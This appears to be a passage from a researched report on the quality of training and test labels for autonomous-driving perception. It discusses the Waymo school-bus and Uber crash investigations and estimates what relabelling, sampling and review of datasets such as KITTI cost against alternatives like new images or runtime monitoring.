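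The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report of 3 March, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

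The immediate cause on 12 January was therefore a person's mistake, which more training images would not have corrected. However, the software requested help with a bus whose lights were flashing in clear daylight. Its recognition of the signals may have been uncertain, or it may have been following a rule to request help in all such cases. The preliminary report doesn't specify which, and it doesn't determine the probable cause.

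Another violation followed on 14 January. Austin had issued 25 tickets by 9 March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* that the NTSB had added a 25 March incident to its inquiry. None of the school bus incidents that Waymo and the NTSB have described involved a collision. In a separate case in January, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

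NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026 and announced it three days later. A recall query examines whether a safety recall fixed the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the violations NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had reported the update as complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

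Neither statement shows whether the update worked. If a fleet had 20 violations in the 10 weeks before an update and 30 in the 40 weeks after it, most would have happened afterwards, although the weekly rate fell from 2 to 0.75. NHTSA's total count is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The Austin and Atlanta figures include more violations before the update than after it, so NHTSA must either know of later ones the districts have not published or have left out some earlier ones. Waymo's statement covers only citations, which require someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, and the period since March includes the summer holidays.

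The public record does not show that training data caused any of these violations. There is a software explanation for some, a human error in one and no published cause for the rest. NHTSA's query is meant to find out what caused the violations that occurred after the update, and the NTSB has not yet published its final report. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects that report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

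### What the NTSB established about the Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's records to reconstruct what its software did.

The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to handle pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not determine in time that she was walking into the car's lane. When it detected the danger,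 a built-in one-second delay, meant to prevent unnecessary braking, left no time to avoid her.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety management among the contributing factors. A shortage of training images of people pushing bicycles could explain why the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, but the NTSB did not name a shortage as a cause. Even with more images, Uber would have had to change the design to make the software keep the pedestrian's earlier positions and to remove the one-second delay before braking.

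## What systematic inspection costs

Inspecting data takes the time of annotators, engineers and computers, which a team could otherwise spend on other safety measures. Annotators' time is the easiest to measure, because labelling software can record how long each answer takes.

### Relabelling KITTI's pedestrians

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* describes REC✓D, a procedure in which a program proposes likely label errors and several people check each proposal. To measure how many errors such a procedure misses, the researchers had people relabel every pedestrian in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. They tried several ways of drawing and validating the boxes and recorded the working time.

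| Task | Working time per box |
|---|---|
| Draw a box directly | 44 seconds |
| Mark the person with a point, then merge boxes drawn by three people | 93 seconds |
| Combine the results of both methods | 104 seconds |
| Ask 11 people whether the box shows a pedestrian | 38 seconds |
| Ask 11 people whether it shows a real human and 11 whether the person is standing or walking | 57 seconds |
| The same, with more answers for disputed boxes | 78 seconds |
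| Final validation, with 48 answers on average | 125 seconds |

The 38 seconds are the total for 11 people, who each needed about 3.4 seconds. A final label took 104 seconds to draw and 125 to validate, or nearly four minutes in total, which cost about 29 cents at the annotators' pay of €4.50 an hour. These times leave out the removal of duplicate boxes, which the researchers did by hand and found slow. When experts checked 200 random images with 377 final pedestrian labels, they found only two missing pedestrians and three duplicates.

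According to the study, at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. This figure covers people at least 25 pixels high, outside the "don't care" regions, who, based on the votes, were pedestrians with a probability of at least 80%. Of these, 97 had no label and 109 had a badly placed one, which makes 206 errors, or about 18% (206 / (206 + 896)). Counting pedestrians of any size anywhere in the image, with a probability of at least 50%, gives 862 errors, or 49%. Raising the minimum height from 25 to 40 pixels leaves 129 errors, or 13%, so 18% is not the lowest figure that can be drawn from the data.

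The researchers then tested how many errors the existing detection methods could find. Among people at least 25 pixels high, this time including the "don't care" regions, there were 330 errors to find. The detectors Cascade R-CNN and YOLOX included 260 and 186 of them in their detections, so even a reviewer who checked every detection would have missed 21% of the errors with Cascade R-CNN and 44% with YOLOX. The often-quoted figure of up to 66% missed applies to the loosest count, which includes people who appear very small. Still, most of the methods found 150 to 200 errors with no more labour than the least laborious way of labelling by hand.

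### When corrections add errors

The cheapest validation in the study asked 11 people a single question. The researchers compared its results with the final labels and found that it had introduced several hundred errors. They concluded that low-quality labelling can introduce more errors than it removes.

One reason is that a small group of voters can easily give the wrong answer on a difficult image. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a distant figure a pedestrian. If 11 annotators vote, there is a 25% chance that most will say it is not one. With 33 voters, that chance falls to about 12%.

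The other reason is that most labels are already correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a cheap check gives the wrong answer 8% of the time. It corrects 46 of the 50 wrong labels but introduces errors into 76 of the 950 correct ones, so 80 labels are wrong afterwards. When a team checks every label, the final error rate is the error rate of the check, so the check has to be more accurate than the original labels to reduce errors.

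Ranking makes a cheap check less risky because a larger share of the labels under review are wrong. If 57 of 100 flagged items are real errors, the check repairs about 52 and introduces about 3 new errors. If 18 of 1,000 flagged items are real missing objects, the check adds about 17 correct boxes and 79 false ones.

### Ranked review, full review or starting again

The benchmark by Penquitt and colleagues can be used to estimate how much work ranking saves. Its precision and detection rates for KITTI appear to come from the 1,497 images the researchers set aside for validation. Those images contain 752 errors under the strict criterion, and the published rates under that criterion correspond to whole numbers of errors out of 752. For example, 48.80% is 367 of 752. Under the loose criterion, the same images contain 7,170 errors.

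Eleven answers about a KITTI object took 18.5 seconds in this study, about half as long as in the earlier study. The table uses both times. Its last column combines results from two studies, so it is only an illustration.

| Approach | Checks | Errors found | Hours at 18.5 seconds | Hours at 38 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank detections by confidence and stop at the best cut-off | 7,900 | 4,460 | 40 | 83 |
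| Check every unmatched detection | 403,000 | 7,170 | 2,070 | 4,240 |

KITTI has about 30,900 errors under the loose criterion. If the same rates held for the whole dataset, ranked review would take about 34,000 checks, or 360 hours at 38 seconds each. Reviewing every unmatched detection would take about 1.7 million checks, or 18,000 hours. At 18.5 seconds per check, the totals would be about 175 and 8,900 hours.

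In the validation images, ranked review takes half a minute per error at the faster speed. Finding the remaining 2,700 errors requires checking all the other detections, which takes 2,070 hours, or about 45 minutes per error. Collecting one answer per detection instead of eleven, at 2 seconds each, would cut the total to about 220 hours, but one person's answer is much less reliable than eleven people's.

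At that rate, labelling the images again would take less time. The recorded times suggest that relabelling all of KITTI took roughly 1,040 hours. Three people searched each image for each of seven classes (150 hours), two people drew or checked each of 65,711 boxes (270 hours), and at least 11 voted on the class of each object (620 hours). Relabelling only the validation images, a fifth of the total, would take about 210 hours. Ranked review takes about a fifth as long and finds 62% of the errors.

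Finding only large, unmistakable errors takes much less time. Under the strict criterion, the best ranking method, MetaDetect, would find 358 of the 752 errors with about 1,000 checks, which take five hours. A team could do this before every release.

Penquitt and colleagues commissioned 5,000 hours of annotation for the four datasets together, again at €4.50 an hour, for a total of €22,500. This produced about 227,000 boxes, at an average of 79 seconds and 10 cents each. These figures exclude the time experts spent looking for missing objects and removing duplicates. The budget was still too small to cover COCO's 118,000 training images.

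### How large a sample has to be

A team that only wants to know how good its labels are can check a random sample. As with rare conditions, if a share p of the labels are wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If the team finds no errors in 300 random labels, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all the labels are wrong. At 38 seconds per label, this check takes about three hours.

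Inspection takes much longer when the error limit is stricter or must be met separately for each condition. Showing an error rate below 0.1% requires checking 3,000 labels. Showing it separately for 50 conditions, such as pedestrians in rain at night, requires checking 150,000 labels, which takes about 1,600 hours. A team can reduce the work by setting limits according to risk. A limit of 0.1% for the five most dangerous conditions and 1% for the other 45 requires checking 28,500 labels, which takes about 300 hours.

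Labels within the error limit can also fail such a test. If 0.05% of the labels in a condition are wrong, which is half the limit, a sample of 3,000 has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. If 0.01% are wrong, the chance is 74% for one condition, but the chance that the samples for all 50 conditions contain no errors is less than one in a million. The team can allow one error per sample if it checks about 4,700 labels per condition.

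Reviewers also make mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly rejects one correct label in 200 will report about 15 errors in a sample of 3,000 correct labels, so someone has to check each reported error again. Reviewers can also overlook errors and let a bad dataset pass. Checking a sample of existing labels cannot show how many labels are missing. To estimate that, the team has to have people search randomly chosen images for unlabelled objects.

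### Showing reviewers where to look

Reviewers may also work faster if the software shows them which boxes are doubtful. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, had 120 online participants correct the position and size of boxes that a detector had drawn on KITTI images. Half of the participants saw ordinary boxes, while the rest saw boxes coloured from blue to red according to the detector's uncertainty about their position.

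The participants with coloured boxes took 24.8 seconds per image, 7.2% less than the 26.7 seconds the other group took. Their boxes also matched the researchers' reference boxes slightly better, with an average overlap (IoU) of 89.0% compared with 88.3%. The detector's original boxes had an overlap of 86.9%, so most of the improvement came from having people correct them, with or without colours.

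The evidence for both effects is weaker in stricter tests. In a two-sided test that allows for differences between participants, a time saving this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the colours made no difference. For box quality, the figure is about 14% when the test also accounts for the quality of the detector's boxes. The evidence for better box quality was stronger on medium and difficult images. Saving 1.9 seconds on each of the 7,481 KITTI images would save about four hours in total.

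The colours also made participants less likely to edit the blue boxes. This saves effort if the detector's uncertainty estimates are accurate, but a misplaced box with low estimated uncertainty may get less attention than before. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest occasionally sending some low-uncertainty boxes for explicit review.

The test measured only how well participants adjusted existing boxes, so it does not show whether colours help people notice missing ones. Missing boxes were the larger problem in these images. When three of the researchers relabelled the 97 images in the experiment, they added 430 boxes to the original 566 and removed 41.

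### Engineers and computers

Annotators' pay can be less than half of the total cost. Suppose six engineers carry out a HAZOP on 50 dataset requirements, applying seven guide words to each and spending five minutes on each combination. The meetings last about 29 hours, which is 175 hours of working time for the six engineers combined. At €60 an hour per engineer, that costs €10,500, compared with the €7,200 paid for 1,600 hours of annotation at €4.50 an hour. The meeting times and the engineers' rate are assumptions, which a team can replace with its own figures after the first session.

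Retraining time depends on the size of the model. Penquitt and colleagues needed one to two hours to adapt a detector to a new dataset on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. Training Cascade R-CNN for the ranking tests took 12 to 15 hours per dataset. To test whether a data defect caused a failure, a team might train a model five times on the old data and five times on the corrected data. That would take 10 to 20 processor hours for the adapted detector and 120 to 150 for Cascade R-CNN. A production model may take much longer.

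A team can estimate the time simulation takes in the same way. If 1,000 scenarios last 30 seconds each and the team runs each one 14 times to catch occasional failures, the runs take 117 hours at normal speed. Repeating them in two more simulators brings the total to 350 hours. Many computers can share this work, but engineers still have to examine the failures. If 50 scenarios fail and each takes two hours to explain, engineers spend another 100 hours on skilled work.

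Automation makes the largest difference for tagging. Tagging 90,000 driving scenes would take the SCOUT model about 183 hours of computing, while people would need at least 15,000 hours.

### Whether to spend the money elsewhere

The case for inspection is strongest for test data. Collecting more training images does not correct a test set that counts missed pedestrians as correct, and a team relies on its test results to judge whether other improvements have worked. Test sets are also usually smaller than training sets, so careful relabelling costs less.

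For training data, the evidence is weaker. Penquitt and colleagues trained three detectors on the original labels and again on their new ones. The new training sets had 6% more labels for Cityscapes and 8% more for Pascal VOC. On these two datasets, training on the new labels raised scores by 0.3 to 1.8 points out of 100 when the detectors were tested against the new labels. Against the original test labels, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 0.7. Differences this small may partly reflect chance variation between training runs, and an average score could hide a larger benefit for a rare and dangerous case. The much larger changes on KITTI mostly reflect its different labelling convention.

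The alternative is to label new images. At the speed of the KITTI relabelling, about eight minutes per image, the 40 hours of ranked review that find 4,460 errors is enough to label about 290 new images. These could be worth more than thousands of corrected boxes around distant parked cars if they show flooded roads and the dataset has no such images, but they will probably change little if they add ordinary street scenes to a dataset that already has plenty. The estimate also leaves out the cost of recording the images, which can be high for rare weather. Targeted images did improve accuracy in the SEDE study, but they came from a simulator that could produce the failing condition on demand.

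Researchers who publish datasets have some incentive to prefer size to accuracy. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024) gives each dataset an impact score of up to 100 points, including up to 60 for citations and up to 10 for the number of frames. The score does not include label accuracy, which the survey discusses separately.

Testing the whole vehicle can reveal faults that no inspection of labels would find, such as the braking delay in the Uber car or the priorities that Waymo changed after its school bus violations. Tests can also show where inspection is worthwhile. The MLEAP project similarly advises using the trained model's behaviour to find gaps in the data.

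Runtime monitoring, which checks the component's output while the vehicle is driving, can catch errors whatever their cause. Suppose a detector misses 10 pedestrians in 1,000 and better labels reduce this to 9. A radar check that catches 80% of the misses would reduce the original 10 to 2, or to 1.8 if combined with the better labels. The radar check helps more in this example, but it may also cause false alarms and unnecessary braking. If it needs €10 of extra hardware per car, it costs €1 million for 100,000 cars, while a team pays for correcting a dataset only once. The check may also be less effective than it appears in tests if both sensors tend to miss the same pedestrians, and the team needs accurate labels to find that out.

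These comparisons depend on the dataset, so a team can start with a few small checks before committing a larger budget. It could verify 300 random labels, search some random images for missing objects and review the 1,000 most suspicious labels, which together take a few days of annotation. If the errors are concentrated in one condition, such as pedestrians at night, relabelling that part of the data is a sensible next step. If the labels are good but the vehicle still fails at night, time is better spent on new night recordings, whole-vehicle tests or a second sensor.
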